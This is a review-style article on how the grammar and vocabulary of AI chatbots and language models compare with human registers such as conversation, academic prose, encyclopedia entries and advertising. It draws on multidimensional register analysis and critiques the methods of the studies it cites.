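| One reader, who can answer | "you", questions, present tense | more involved (dimension 1) |
| A request for information | nouns, prepositions, adjectives before nouns | more informational (dimension 1) |
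| Typing, with no need to hold the floor | few words such as "well" and "you know" | more informational (dimension 1) |
| Few events to recount | few past-tense verbs, little "he" or "she" | less narrative (dimension 2) |
| No shared past or place | relative clauses, few words such as "here" or "yesterday" | more explicit (dimension 3) |
| A request for advice | infinitives, "should", "will", "if" clauses | higher on "persuasion" (dimension 4) |

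The predictions for the first dimension conflict. A well-adapted reply could have many instances of "you" and many nouns, and so score somewhere in the middle. Typing alone doesn't determine the score. People in chat rooms type highly involved language, full of pronouns, questions and contractions, but they are mostly there for company and their messages are short.

An AI assistant is better compared to a person who answers strangers' questions for a living than to friends talking. *Chatbots language design* used the Biber Tagger to compare a collection of everyday dialogues with chats in which human assistants helped tourists, and found that a range of features occurred at significantly different rates. So an AI assistant that doesn't sound like friends talking isn't necessarily doing anything odd, since a person in the same job might not sound like that either.

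Message lengths are also more uneven in a chat with an AI assistant than in most conversation. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) compared 15,881 long WildChat conversations with 10,784 conversations between pairs of people who had been given things to read and discuss. The people wrote messages of nearly equal length. In the ChatGPT conversations, the user's messages were about half as long as the replies, and the replies were about 16 times as long as the messages of the corresponding human speakers. An assistant's turn is therefore often closer to a short article than to a turn in a discussion, which is another reason to expect informational grammar.

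### A bot that plays a colleague

The most detailed evidence comes from *Evaluating chatbot authenticity in simulations of spoken interaction*, a manuscript in Lancaster University's repository. It examines AiBC, a system the British Council was developing to let adult learners of English practise workplace talk. For instance, a learner might have to choose a new sales strategy and defend it to a ChatGPT-powered bot playing a line manager. Learners may pick up the bot's habits, so the researchers wanted to know whether it talked like a person.

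A second bot, rather than a real learner, took the other part in each five-turn simulation. The prompt gave the main bot a friendly, supportive personality and told it to speak like a young British person, in a casual but professional style. It also limited a typical turn to 35 words. The researchers ran 600 simulations, 100 for each combination of model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) and temperature (0, 0.5 or 1). Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, and at 0 the model almost always picks the most likely one.

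For comparison, the researchers used the British National Corpus 2014 (BNC2014), which has more than 100 million words of recent British English. Its sections range from talk among friends and relatives to official documents. They ran their own factor analysis and found three dimensions, so the positions cannot be converted into scores on Biber's scales. These were the main loadings:

| Dimension | Positive loadings | Negative loadings |
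|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved–informational | contractions 0.85, present tense 0.70, second-person pronouns 0.53, "so" or "well" at the start 0.51, negation with "not" 0.51, verbs such as "think" 0.50, first-person pronouns 0.48, "you know" 0.46 | prepositions −0.65, nominalisations −0.52, passives −0.44 |
| 2. Narrative–descriptive | past tense 1.02, third-person pronouns 0.48, verbs of saying 0.40 | adjectives −0.36 |
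| 3. Infinitival–informationally dense | infinitive marker "to" 0.33 | nouns other than nominalisations −0.92, lexical density −0.55 |

(The loading of 1.02 looks like a mistake but need not be one, since loadings can exceed 1 when the factors correlate with each other.)

The first dimension closely resembles Biber's, which runs from involved to informational language. Informal speech was the most involved, followed by texts written to be spoken, such as television scripts, then by fiction and online language (blogs, social media posts and emails). Newspapers, magazines, academic prose and official documents were closer to the informational end. The bots fell between the scripts and the online language, so even with instructions to chat casually, they were less involved than scripts written to imitate speech.

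The result for the second dimension can't support much because the manuscript describes it inconsistently. It reports that the bots clustered "towards the narrative side", but the next sentence says this suggests a more descriptive or expository style, and the discussion also calls the bots more descriptive than informal speech. "Narrative side" is probably a slip, since the bots' neighbours on the scale were magazines and online language. The manuscript also names the model version as the main influence on where the bots fell along this dimension, but then reports that the two versions clustered closely together, apart from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1.

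The bots' scores varied widely on the third dimension, and GPT-4 at temperature 0 was near the dense end, with magazines and official documents. This dimension has only three defining features and accounts for the least variation of the three dimensions, but the density also appears in the researchers' separate counts of a few features of speech. Lexical density is the share of words that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Stance markers are expressions of certainty or doubt, such as "I think", "maybe" and "certainly". Pragmatic markers, such as "oh", "okay" and "well", help manage a conversation. Amplifiers are words such as "absolutely", and downtoners are words such as "almost". All these measures except lexical density are rates per 1,000 words.

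| Texts | Lexical density | Stance markers | Pragmatic markers | Amplifiers and downtoners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal speech | 0.50 | 15.6 | 50.0 | 3.9 |
| Written to be spoken | 0.55 | 8.3 | 14.3 | 3.4 |
| Online language | 0.58 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Academic prose | 0.60 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 at temperature 0 | 4.6–5.3 | none or hardly any | at most 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 0.60 at temperature 0 | 0.1–2.7 | 0–4.3 | below 1.2 |

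Four of the six set-ups did not differ significantly from academic prose or online language in lexical density. GPT-4 at temperature 0 was significantly denser than academic prose, although both averages round to 0.60. All six used far fewer stance markers than informal speech. GPT-3.5 used them at about the same rate as online language, while GPT-4 at temperature 0 produced 0.1 per 1,000 words, or about one marker in all 100 simulations. Informal speech of the same length would contain about 165.

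These counts explain how the bots could be halfway to speech on the first dimension while their vocabulary was as dense as that of academic prose. Contractions, "you" and the present tense have the largest positive loadings on that dimension, and a bot can supply all three in a question such as "What's your evidence for this?" The features the bots lacked were mostly the small words that people use to hedge and to react to each other. When they did use an amplifier, it was typically in a set phrase such as "Absolutely, [name]!" or "I completely agree". This mix of conversational grammar and dense vocabulary is close to what you would expect given the situation of a chat, but the researchers wanted the bots to imitate speech.

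In a small study of apologies, the main bot always responded when the second bot admitted a mistake. The researchers collected 281 expressions it used in these responses, in 27 different forms. Fourteen of the forms occur in the informal speech of BNC2014, five occur only in its written sections, and eight, including "Oh, a twist" and "That's a needed clarification", do not occur in the corpus at all. (The text gives ten for the last group, but the manuscript's list shows eight.) The odd phrases were rare, though. "No worries" alone accounted for 193 of the 281 expressions, so a listener would probably have noticed the repetition first.

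### How far the Lancaster result can be trusted

Even the size of the corpus is uncertain. The abstract gives approximately 290,000 words, but the six sets listed in the manuscript add up to 91,237 tokens. The larger figure may include the second bot's turns. Five turns of about 35 words make 175 words, close to the GPT-3.5 simulations' average of 183 to 185 tokens, so the smaller figure fits the main bot's turns alone. The manuscript doesn't say this, and the smaller figure is safer to use.

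The texts average only 106 to 185 tokens, too few for stable rates. Averaging over 100 texts can make up for this, but only if the texts differ from each other, and at temperature 0 they may not. The GPT-3.5 simulations at that setting have a standard deviation of only 7.5 tokens in length and 0.004 in lexical density, which suggests nearly the same conversation repeated 100 times. The significance tests treat these as 100 independent observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

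This matters most for the findings about temperature. On the first dimension, the Lancaster study found that texts at temperature 0 were more involved and those at temperature 1 more informational, whichever model wrote them. If each set at temperature 0 is close to a single conversation, the difference could depend on how those two conversations happened to go. The other counts show no consistent effect of temperature. GPT-3.5 had its lowest lexical density at temperature 0, while GPT-4 had its highest. In GPT-4, pragmatic markers became more frequent as the temperature rose, which made its texts more like speech. The researchers conclude that the settings have largely unpredictable effects.

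The comparison with informal speech is also somewhat unfair to the bots. BNC2014 contains conversations between friends and relatives, whereas the bot was playing a manager or a company representative in a meeting. People in that role would presumably say "oh" and "you know" less than they do at home. The researchers recommend building special reference corpora for particular uses, and recordings of real workplace meetings would have made a fairer test here. The limit of 35 words per turn may also have reduced the bots' use of such expressions, since the easiest way to shorten a sentence is to drop the words that carry no information.

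The default voice of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was probably more informational than these simulations, though nobody has checked. Most of the set-up pushed the bots towards involvement. The prompt asked for casual language, and the bots had to keep the other speaker talking, which calls for questions and "you". An ordinary reply about tax or Python has neither requirement, and it is much longer. Both models are also several generations old, but newer ones do not obviously match human speech. All seven of the open-source models that Nieth and colleagues tested were less involved than people when they imitated spoken conversation.

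### Three chatbots write a dialogue

An earlier comparison, Chen and Ren's *Does AI Chatbot Have A Conversation Style?* (2024), is mostly of historical interest. They had ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot each write ten conversations "between people", each about 1,000 words long, and scored them on Biber's original dimensions using Nini's free tagger, MAT. The last row of the table repeats Biber's averages for face-to-face conversation.

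| Source | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Dim. 5 | Dim. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −2.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 | −4.3 | −1.1 | −1.6 |
| Claude | 16.5 | −2.0 | −2.5 | 1.8 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Copilot | 29.6 | −4.8 | −0.4 | −3.2 | −3.2 | −3.0 |
| Human conversation | 35.3 | −0.6 | −3.9 | −0.3 | −3.2 | 0.3 |

On the first dimension, Copilot came fairly close to real conversation, Claude was near personal letters (19.5), and ChatGPT was near general fiction (−0.8). Chen and Ren conclude that each chatbot has its own conversation style and that ChatGPT was the worst at imitating conversation.

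The second conclusion may be unfair to ChatGPT. A request to "write a conversation" could produce a bare script from one model and a scene from a story, with description and "she said", from another. ChatGPT's scores fit a scene, since they are high on the narrative dimension and MAT classified the texts as "general narrative exposition". If ChatGPT did write scenes, the models differed in how they interpreted the request at least as much as in how they handle conversation.

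Because MAT labelled Claude "involved persuasion", Chen and Ren also suggested that it tends to sway the user and may be more argumentative. But Claude was writing lines for invented people, with no user in the dialogue to sway. Its score of 1.8 on the persuasion dimension is about average for Biber's articles on hobbies. Ten texts from each chatbot, with no named model versions, are also too few for conclusions about character. (The paper's discussion of its limits mentions 30 samples per chatbot, but its methods section makes clear that there were 30 in total.) Copilot ran on OpenAI's models at the time, so the largest gap in the table is between two products with related models. If the gap is real, much of it probably came from the instructions and settings around the model.

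### Users change their language too

An assistant's register also depends on the person it is talking to, and people seem to write to an assistant somewhat differently from how they write to each other. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared customers' messages to human service agents with customers' messages to an assistant built on a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated every message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to people scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. They were no more informative, clear or emotional.

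To illustrate the two extremes, Zhang and Yu had a model rewrite a polite request for help with a trip to Paris. The terse version was "paris next month. flights hotels?" Real messages to assistants differ from messages to people by much less than that. The data are private, and Zhang and Yu publish only relative differences, so nobody else can check whether the two groups of customers had similar problems. The ratings are also a model's judgments, not counts of features, so they are hard to compare with results from multidimensional analysis.

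Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, seems at first to contradict them. She measured how far each side in WildChat picks up the other's words. For any feature, such as negation, the score is the share of replies that contain it when the previous message did, minus the share of all replies that contain it:

convergence = P(feature in reply, given feature in previous message) − P(feature in reply)

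If half of all replies contained a negative word, a score of 0.21 would mean that 71% of replies to messages with a negative word also contained one. On average across classes of function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, users scored 0.035 towards ChatGPT. Speakers in two collections of human dialogue scored between 0.020 and 0.036 towards each other. By this measure, users adapt to ChatGPT about as much as they adapt to people.

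Both findings can be true because Zhang and Yu measured the level of politeness, while Blevins measured how much one speaker's choices follow the other's. A customer may be blunter with an assistant from the first message and still echo its words at the normal rate.

More surprisingly, she found that ChatGPT echoed its users much more than they echoed it. Its average for function words was 0.068, about double theirs. It scored 0.213 for negation against their 0.081, and 0.442 for common nouns against their 0.141. The same imbalance appeared in all eight languages she tested. Part of the noun result is surely trivial, because an answer to a question about a contract has to mention the contract. ChatGPT's replies are also long, so they have more chances to repeat a word. Her 5,000 English WildChat conversations contain about ten times as many tokens as the same number of technical-support chats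 between people. Length explains the function-word result less easily, because nearly every long text contains a preposition whatever the user wrote, which leaves little room for the score to rise.

Mitiaeva and Xiao combined shared vocabulary, function words, rapport markers and sentiment in one measure, and report that convergence declines as a conversation goes on. Blevins found no consistent trend over time. The two studies selected different conversations and different features. Both found echoing, but their results differ on whether it lasts.

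If ChatGPT picks up pronouns and negatives from the people it answers, the scores in a future analysis of chat logs will depend partly on how users write. A chatty user would tend to get a more involved reply than a terse one, even to the same question. Software developers, who are probably common in WildChat, may therefore have received drier replies than the general public would. A researcher could test this by grouping the replies by how involved the user's message was and scoring each group separately.

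## Does its prose resemble academic writing, encyclopedias or advertising?

Researchers have studied language models' essays and articles much more than their conversations. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) covers 44 studies, of which 14 looked at scientific texts, ten at news and ten at essays. The models wrote almost all of these texts as assigned pieces rather than in the assistant's own voice, and more than half of the studies used GPT-3.5.

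In the most detailed comparison, the student essays ChatGPT wrote were about as dense with nouns as Wikipedia entries, but they had features found in neither students' own essays nor Wikipedia. People often complain that AI prose resembles advertising. The resemblance seems to come mostly from adjectives of praise, which Biber's scales hardly measure.

### Student essays as dense as encyclopedia entries

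Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, compared 100 human texts with 200 by ChatGPT-3.5. Half of the human texts were essays by college students who were native speakers of English, and half were the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia entries. The researchers collected the ChatGPT texts through the API in November 2023, using the same topics and two sets of prompts. The first set asked for a college argumentative essay or a Wikipedia article. The second told the model to pretend to be a college student and write a 1,000-word essay, or to write a 1,000-word encyclopedia page. The model usually fell short, averaging 924 words.

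The study counted 27 function words, such as "the", "not" and "that", which occur in texts on any topic. A method related to factor analysis reduced the counts to two scales. Human essays and human Wikipedia entries differed strongly on both. With the 1,000-word prompts, ChatGPT's essays and encyclopedia pages were statistically indistinguishable on the main scale, and both resembled human Wikipedia entries more than human essays. With the simpler prompts, the two kinds of ChatGPT text differed clearly, but still less than the human texts did. The wording of a prompt can therefore change how much a model adapts to a register, so the results of any study that uses a single prompt may depend on that prompt's wording.

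Dentella and colleagues ran the multidimensional analysis on the 100 human texts and the 100 ChatGPT texts from the 1,000-word prompts. They tagged the texts with Nini's program, MAT, and kept the 20 features that occurred at least five times per 1,000 words. From these they extracted three dimensions, which together account for about half of the variation.

| Dimension | Positive loadings | Negative loadings | Where the texts fall |
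|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information density | verbs of thought 0.66, infinitives 0.63, present tense 0.62, demonstratives 0.60, third-person pronouns 0.52, adverbs 0.51, main-verb "be" 0.49, predicative adjectives 0.41 | nouns −0.93, attributive adjectives −0.52 | human essays towards the positive end; human Wikipedia entries and all ChatGPT texts towards the negative end |
| 2. Human versus ChatGPT | adverbs 0.59, passives 0.54 | nominalisations −0.88, phrases joined by "and" −0.68 | human texts towards the positive end; ChatGPT texts towards the negative end |
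| 3. Non-narrative versus narrative | present tense 0.51 | past tense −0.97, third-person pronouns −0.31 | ChatGPT texts less narrative and less varied than human ones |

When asked for a student essay, ChatGPT wrote prose about as dense as an encyclopedia's on the first dimension. Its vocabulary fits this result, since 18 of its 50 most frequent words were content words, including "ethical", "challenges", "impact", "role" and "various". The top 50 in the human texts included only two, "people" and "other". Some of ChatGPT's content words reflect the essay topics, but students wrote about the same topics without using those words as often.

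This dimension isn't a substitute for Biber's first one, because the 20 features include no contractions, questions, or first- or second-person pronouns. The result shows how densely ChatGPT packed information, but not how it addressed a reader.

Dentella and colleagues suggest that the shortage of verbs and adverbs arises because language models cannot judge whether a statement is true, and so avoid the grammar that ties it to the world. "Snow was falling in Nebraska" is either true or false, while the noun "snow" alone is neither. But human Wikipedia entries are also dense with nouns, and they consist largely of factual claims that can be checked, so a preference for nouns is poor evidence about whether a writer can judge what's true.

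### A dimension that separates people from ChatGPT

The most striking result is that the second dimension separated ChatGPT from people in both essays and encyclopedia entries. Dentella and colleagues report that earlier multidimensional studies did not regularly find this pattern, and they attribute it to how unusual the model's writing is. However, half of the texts in their analysis came from ChatGPT, and mixing two sources can produce such a dimension by itself.

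Suppose that two features, such as nominalisations and phrases joined by "and", vary independently in human texts, and also vary independently in ChatGPT's. Suppose too that ChatGPT's average for each feature is higher by *d* standard deviations. If an analyst puts equal numbers of both kinds of text into one corpus, the two features will correlate:

r = d² ÷ (d² + 4)

With a difference of two standard deviations, the correlation is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. That is high enough to contribute to a factor, even though neither people nor ChatGPT tends to use the two features together. The factor would show that the sources differ on both features, not that the features serve a shared communicative purpose.

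One check would be to run the analysis on ChatGPT's texts alone and see whether the same features still group together. Another would be to add more human registers. All the human texts came from students or Wikipedia editors, and a company's strategy document might well have as many nominalisations and coordinated phrases as ChatGPT's essays. In that case, the dimension would separate institutional prose, including ChatGPT's, from other prose.

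The differences in individual features are better supported, because newer models show some of them too. The seven open-source models tested by Nieth and colleagues used nominalisations more often than people did in all five registers, except for the Qwen models in fiction. All seven also overused phrases joined by "and" in academic introductions. It is still unclear whether this excess forms a dimension with a function of its own.

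Human academic prose combines many nominalisations with many passives, as in "the evaluation was conducted in two stages". ChatGPT's texts had many nominalisations but few passives. Dentella and colleagues note that advice on formal writing often discourages passives and adverbs. A model that follows such advice can end up using more nominalisations than human writers but few passives, though both are among the most typical features of academic prose.

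### Articles, textbooks and news

*Register alignment of ChatGPT-generated academic texts* compares journal articles and textbooks in biology and history, two registers that share a subject but have different readers. It uses three dimensions: specialised information density versus non-technical synthesis; definition and evaluation of new concepts; and author-centred stance. ChatGPT matched the register of articles moderately well and that of textbooks less well. Its biology textbook excerpts often had the dense, technical style of a journal article.

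Conrad's 1996 multidimensional analysis found important differences between human-written biology textbooks and research articles, according to *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019). A textbook on cell division has to introduce terms that readers of an article are expected to know. ChatGPT apparently adapted better to the topic than to a reader who is still learning it. This might matter for ordinary replies, since many people ask an assistant about subjects they don't know, but a reply to a beginner's question differs from a textbook excerpt.

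*AI-generated vs human-authored texts* (Berber Sardinha, 2024) covered a wider range and used five of Biber's original dimensions. The table gives the main differences between the AI and human texts, as Terčon and Dobrovoljc summarise them. A dash means they mention no difference.

| Register | Involvement | Narrative | Overt persuasion | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic texts | – | less | more | less explicit reference |
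| Essays | less | – | less | very dense information |
| News | less | less | – | – |
| Conversations | less | less | less | more abstract |

A statistical classifier could also tell the AI texts from the human ones fairly easily by their dimension scores. Berber Sardinha concluded that AI had a limited ability to capture the patterns of natural language, and that this countered fears of AI replacing people in written communication. The second conclusion does not follow, because employers and readers may accept a text that differs measurably from a human one. The study also used only one generic prompt for each register, as Nieth and colleagues point out, so the model had little information about the situation it was writing for.

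Newer models still write differently from people. In *Like a Human?*, Bagdasarov and Alves trained classifiers on scientific texts by people, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The classifiers separated human from machine texts with more than 90% success. A classifier can use small but consistent differences, so this result doesn't mean that the machine texts failed as scientific prose.

In the academic introductions that Nieth and colleagues collected, every model except Apertus tended to write more narratively than the human authors, whereas Berber Sardinha found AI-generated academic texts less narrative than human ones. The studies used different models, prompts and kinds of academic text, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the different results.

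Nieth and colleagues found that the models used ordinary nouns, meaning those that are not nominalisations or gerunds, more often than people did in conversation, fiction and how-to articles, but less often in academic writing. The models seem to have moved towards a middle level of noun use rather than writing everything in an academic style. Their texts were also less varied than human ones in every register except conversation. *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* (2025) likewise reports more variation in human texts than in machine texts across subject areas. However, the models used nominalisations and long words more often than people did, even in academic introductions. "Academic" is therefore a poor summary of how these models write, although they use some features of academic grammar more than academics do.

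A text can be about as dense as Wikipedia without being a good imitation of a Wikipedia entry. Terčon and Dobrovoljc cite a 2024 study by Petukhova and colleagues in which AI-written entries differed substantially from human ones and varied a lot between models. AI-written texts modelled on wikiHow, a website of practical instructions, were closer to their human counterparts.

### Letters that turn into articles

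Language teachers use short model texts to show learners how to write a letter, a review or a report. Shimazumi and Berber Sardinha tested whether ChatGPT-3.5 could supply such texts, in a study that Berber Sardinha (2025) describes in detail in *Corpus Linguistics and Artificial Intelligence*. They took 500 human texts, averaging 214 words each, from 43 textbooks and other teaching sources, and had ChatGPT write 500 counterparts. The human texts were also artificial, because they were written as teaching examples, so the study compares ChatGPT's imitations of these registers with human imitations.

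ChatGPT first read a human text and wrote a task that could have led to it. Several hours later, it wrote a new text from the task alone. The researchers extracted their dimensions from the human texts, so no dimension could arise merely because the AI texts were different. This avoids the main problem with Dentella and colleagues' second dimension.

The first dimension has a long name, "Persuasion, speaker engagement, and personal opinion vs. Expression of analysis and technical information". These are its loadings:

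| End of the dimension | Features and loadings |
|---|---|
| Persuasion, engagement and opinion | stance adverbs 0.58, emphatics 0.52, contractions 0.50, first-person pronouns 0.46, main verbs 0.45, "it" 0.42, place adverbials 0.39, omitted "that" 0.39, second-person pronouns 0.33 |
| Analysis and technical information | nominalisations −0.58, word length −0.58, prepositions −0.50, abstract nouns −0.43 |

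Most of the dimension's features belong to Biber's first dimension, so a low score mainly indicates impersonal prose. Despite its name, the dimension has little in common with Biber's fourth, overt persuasion.

ChatGPT's texts scored lower than the human ones in nearly every register. The gap was small in essays, reports and CVs, because people also write these impersonally. It mattered more in registers where the writer should sound like someone talking to another person. One of ChatGPT's informal letters begins with a sentence that a friend would probably expect in a magazine article: "Zoos have always sparked a controversial debate among conservationists, animal lovers, and administrators alike."

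Shimazumi and Berber Sardinha call this register metamorphosis, in which the model produces a text that looks like one register but has the grammar of another. Berber Sardinha gives another example, AI conversations that have proper turn-taking but read like interviews or lists of frequently asked questions. He attributes the problem to a "register deficit", a lack of information about registers in the training data.

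The zoo letter may be a less clear case than it seems. It goes on to discuss the views of "the author", as if the task had asked for a response to an article. ChatGPT also wrote the task, so the change of register may have begun in the task's wording.

"Metamorphosis" also implies that a text has become something else, and a low score on one dimension can't establish that. A letter may differ from human letters without resembling any other human register. The biology textbooks are better evidence because the researchers could compare the AI excerpts directly with journal articles. Dentella and colleagues' essays resembled Wikipedia entries on the first dimension but were unlike any of the human texts on the second. They are more accurately described as essays with the density of an encyclopedia and some additional features of their own.

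### Dense prose that reports nothing

Even a text that matched academic prose on every dimension might not do what academic prose is for. The following sentences are both invented:

> Regular sleep plays a crucial role in the consolidation of memory and in the regulation of mood, highlighting its profound importance for overall health.

> One sleepless night reduced recall of unrelated words in this small sample, perhaps because of fatigue rather than a failure to consolidate memories.

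Each sentence has 24 words, including eight nouns, four adjectives before nouns and five prepositions, so by these counts they are equally dense. But the second reports a result, limits it to one sample and compares two explanations, so another researcher could repeat the experiment or argue with the interpretation. The first gives a reader almost nothing to dispute, because its nominalisations, "consolidation" and "regulation", refer to processes it never describes, and the clause beginning with "highlighting" only restates that sleep is important. Such "-ing" clauses were more frequent in the models' texts than in human ones in nearly all of Nieth and colleagues' comparisons.

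Biber's features were not designed to distinguish writers who have measured something from those who have only mentioned it, so they count the noun "consolidation" the same way in both cases. Testing whether a model argues like an academic requires other measures, such as how often the writer takes responsibility for a claim. Pham (2026), in *Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics*, found that ChatGPT's articles lacked self-mentions, such as "I" or "we", and had fewer expressions of the author's attitude than human-written ones. Human academic prose may be impersonal in its general grammar, but its authors sometimes say what they did and what they think of it.

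### Where human advertising falls

Biber's 23 registers do not include advertising, so his tables have no average to compare an assistant with. In *Register Variation on the Searchable Web*, Biber and Egbert (2021) had ordinary users classify documents from across the searchable web by situation and purpose, which produced eight general categories, several hybrids and 27 specific registers. A set like this is a better place to look for promotional pages than Biber's corpus, but nobody appears to have compared such pages with an assistant's replies.

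Advertising may not have a single position on the scales in any case. Here are two invented notices for a holiday cottage, each 23 words long:

> If you book before Friday, we'll give you a third night free. You should call now, because you won't find a better price.

> A charming stone cottage in the heart of a historic village, with stunning views of the valley and easy access to award-winning restaurants.

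The first notice has four instances of "you", one of "we" and two contractions, all of which raise its score on Biber's first dimension. It also has "will" twice (once in "won't"), "should" and an "if" clause, all of which count towards overt persuasion on the fourth. The second notice has no pronouns, modal verbs, "if" clauses or main verb. Its eight nouns, five adjectives before nouns and five prepositions place it at the informational end of the first dimension, and it has none of the features of the fourth.

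Both notices are meant to sell the cottage. The first urges the reader to act and the second praises the cottage, but only urging counts as persuasion on Biber's scale. Many real advertisements do both. Biber, Egbert and Davies identified "hybrid" web documents that combine the characteristics of several general categories, and a hotel page that describes its rooms to attract guests could plausibly be one. An average score for all advertising would hide the difference between urging and praise.

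### Do assistants sound like advertisements?

Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a guide for editors who look for undisclosed AI text, is one source of the complaint that AI prose reads like advertising. *LLM writing is shallow and superficial* (2025) quotes the guide's warning that language models struggle to keep a neutral tone, especially when writing about cultural heritage, and its list of suspicious expressions, which includes "breathtaking", "nestled" and "rich cultural heritage". The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* reproduces a passage about the Algerian city of Douéra that ends, "With its coastal charm and convenient location, Douera captivates both residents and visitors alike."

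That sentence resembles the second cottage notice. Five of its fourteen words are nouns, two are adjectives before nouns, and it joins two pairs of phrases with "and". It contains no infinitive, modal verb or "if" clause, so nothing in it counts as overt persuasion. Its grammar is much like that of the dense, coordinated prose that Dentella and colleagues found in ChatGPT's essays. On Biber's first dimension, "breathtaking" before a noun lowers the score exactly as "municipal" would. Adding praise can therefore make a passage that reads like a brochure score as more informational, like an encyclopedia entry.

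Most measurements of overt persuasion contradict the complaint. Berber Sardinha's AI essays and conversations were less persuasive than human ones, although the AI academic texts were more so. Nieth and colleagues found that how-to articles and stories by people tended to score higher on Biber's fourth dimension, which measures overt persuasion, than those by the newer models. The how-to result is the most relevant to an assistant, since practical advice tends to raise the score, but an ordinary reply that recommends a course of action could still score differently.

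Praise is harder to measure, partly because the evidence on adjectives is contradictory. Nieth and colleagues, like Dentella and colleagues, found more adjectives before nouns in AI text than in human text, except in the Qwen models' fiction. Several older studies in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey found fewer adjectives or adjectival modifiers. The studies cover different models and registers. But even a consistent excess would not establish a promotional tone, because adjective counts include neutral words such as "annual" and "renal" as well as words of praise such as "stunning".

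*Hype or not?* (2025) describes a method that could test the complaint that assistants' replies sound like advertising much more directly than Biber's scales can. It starts from a list of 140 adjectives that can be promotional in biomedical writing. Words such as "essential" and "meticulous" can also be neutral, as in "essential amino acid", so the researchers had people judge 550 sentences from grant abstracts in context and then trained language-processing models to make the same distinction. The paper also shows that promotional language is common enough in human academic writing to worry scientists. A model that calls every finding "crucial" may therefore sound like an advertisement to one reader and a grant application to another.

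The writing task also affects how promotional a model's prose is. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) compares persuasive texts by people and language models. Comparative and superlative adverbs such as "more" and "best" were more frequent in the AI texts that intensified persuasion than in human texts. By contrast, Terčon and Dobrovoljc cite a study in which AI text had fewer comparative and superlative structures than human text. The frequent comparatives and superlatives may therefore come more from the assignment than from the model's usual style.

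Hotel reviews also show that AI style depends on the task. In one study in the survey, AI reviews were more emotional and descriptive than human reviews, while three studies that included other kinds of text found AI writing more neutral. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), experienced readers said that one clue to AI text was a tone that is always neutral or positive. They mentioned tone (9.3%) less often than formality (12.3%) or over-explaining (19.5%). One reader doubted that an AI would describe food with adjectives as adventurous as "chunky", "musky" or "thin".

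The complaint that assistants sound like advertising is plausible for their vocabulary, especially when they write about places, culture or products, but no one has yet shown how common promotional wording is in ordinary replies. The grammatical evidence gives little support to the stronger claim that assistants write like salespeople urging the reader to act.

A related pattern appears in song lyrics written by models, though lyrics aren't advertising. Delfino and Berber Sardinha compared 2,000 human song lyrics with 2,000 by ChatGPT-4, Gemini and two versions of Llama 2, analysing which words occurred together rather than which grammatical features did. According to Berber Sardinha, the models turned the historical conflicts of rap into general stories of virtue and empowerment.

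## Is it the training data or the instruction tuning that puts the assistant there?

The best evidence comes from comparing models before and after instruction tuning, and it points to the tuning. When continuing human texts, the base versions of Meta's Llama 3 models used most grammatical features about as often as people do, while the tuned versions did not. However, these continuations were imitations of human writing rather than ordinary replies, and it is much less clear which part of tuning causes the change.

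### Seven continuations of one text

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, built a corpus in which people and models continue the same texts. They started with 12,000 human texts in six categories: academic writing, news, fiction, speech (such as podcast transcripts), blogs, and film and television scripts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words each from every text. They gave a model the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second passage. The first passage gives the model a long sample of the register, which is far more help than an instruction to write "a news article".

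To check that the results did not depend on the first set of texts, the researchers built a second corpus in the same way from eight registers of the Corpus of Contemporary American English. After they removed texts for which any model refused or gave an unusable answer, 8,290 human texts remained in the first corpus and 9,615 in the second, each with continuations by all the models.

There were six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and Llama 3 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), each as a base model and as a tuned "Instruct" model. The researchers counted 66 Biber features and compared the rates directly, without calculating dimension scores. These are the main results for GPT-4o:

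| Feature | GPT-4o's rate as a multiple of the human rate | Effect size (Cohen's *d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| "That" clauses as subject | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Nominalisations | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Phrases joined by "and" | 1.9 | 0.81 |
| Passives that name no agent | about 0.5 | – |

Cohen's *d* measures the difference between two means in units of standard deviation, and by convention 0.8 is large. This GPT-4o sentence has two participial clauses: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows."

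The tuned Llama models also overused the first four features. Across all four tuned models, participial clauses were two to five times as common as in human text, and nominalisations 1.5 to 2 times. The Llama base models were much closer to human rates. The 70-billion-parameter models generally showed the same patterns as the smaller ones. Tuning did not give every model the same grammar, however. Both GPT-4o models underused "and" to join clauses and overused downtoners such as "barely", while the Llama models did the reverse.

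Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts, whatever the register, and "amidst" in 27%. The tuned Llama models overused "palpable" and "unease". The base models' most overused words were mostly accidents. The smaller one used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because a single text repeated the name 308 times.

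Reinhart and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify the source of a text from its Biber features alone. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven possible sources. It mostly erred by confusing two sizes of the same model. It misclassified 4.2% of the models' texts as human and 9.8% of the human texts as a model's.

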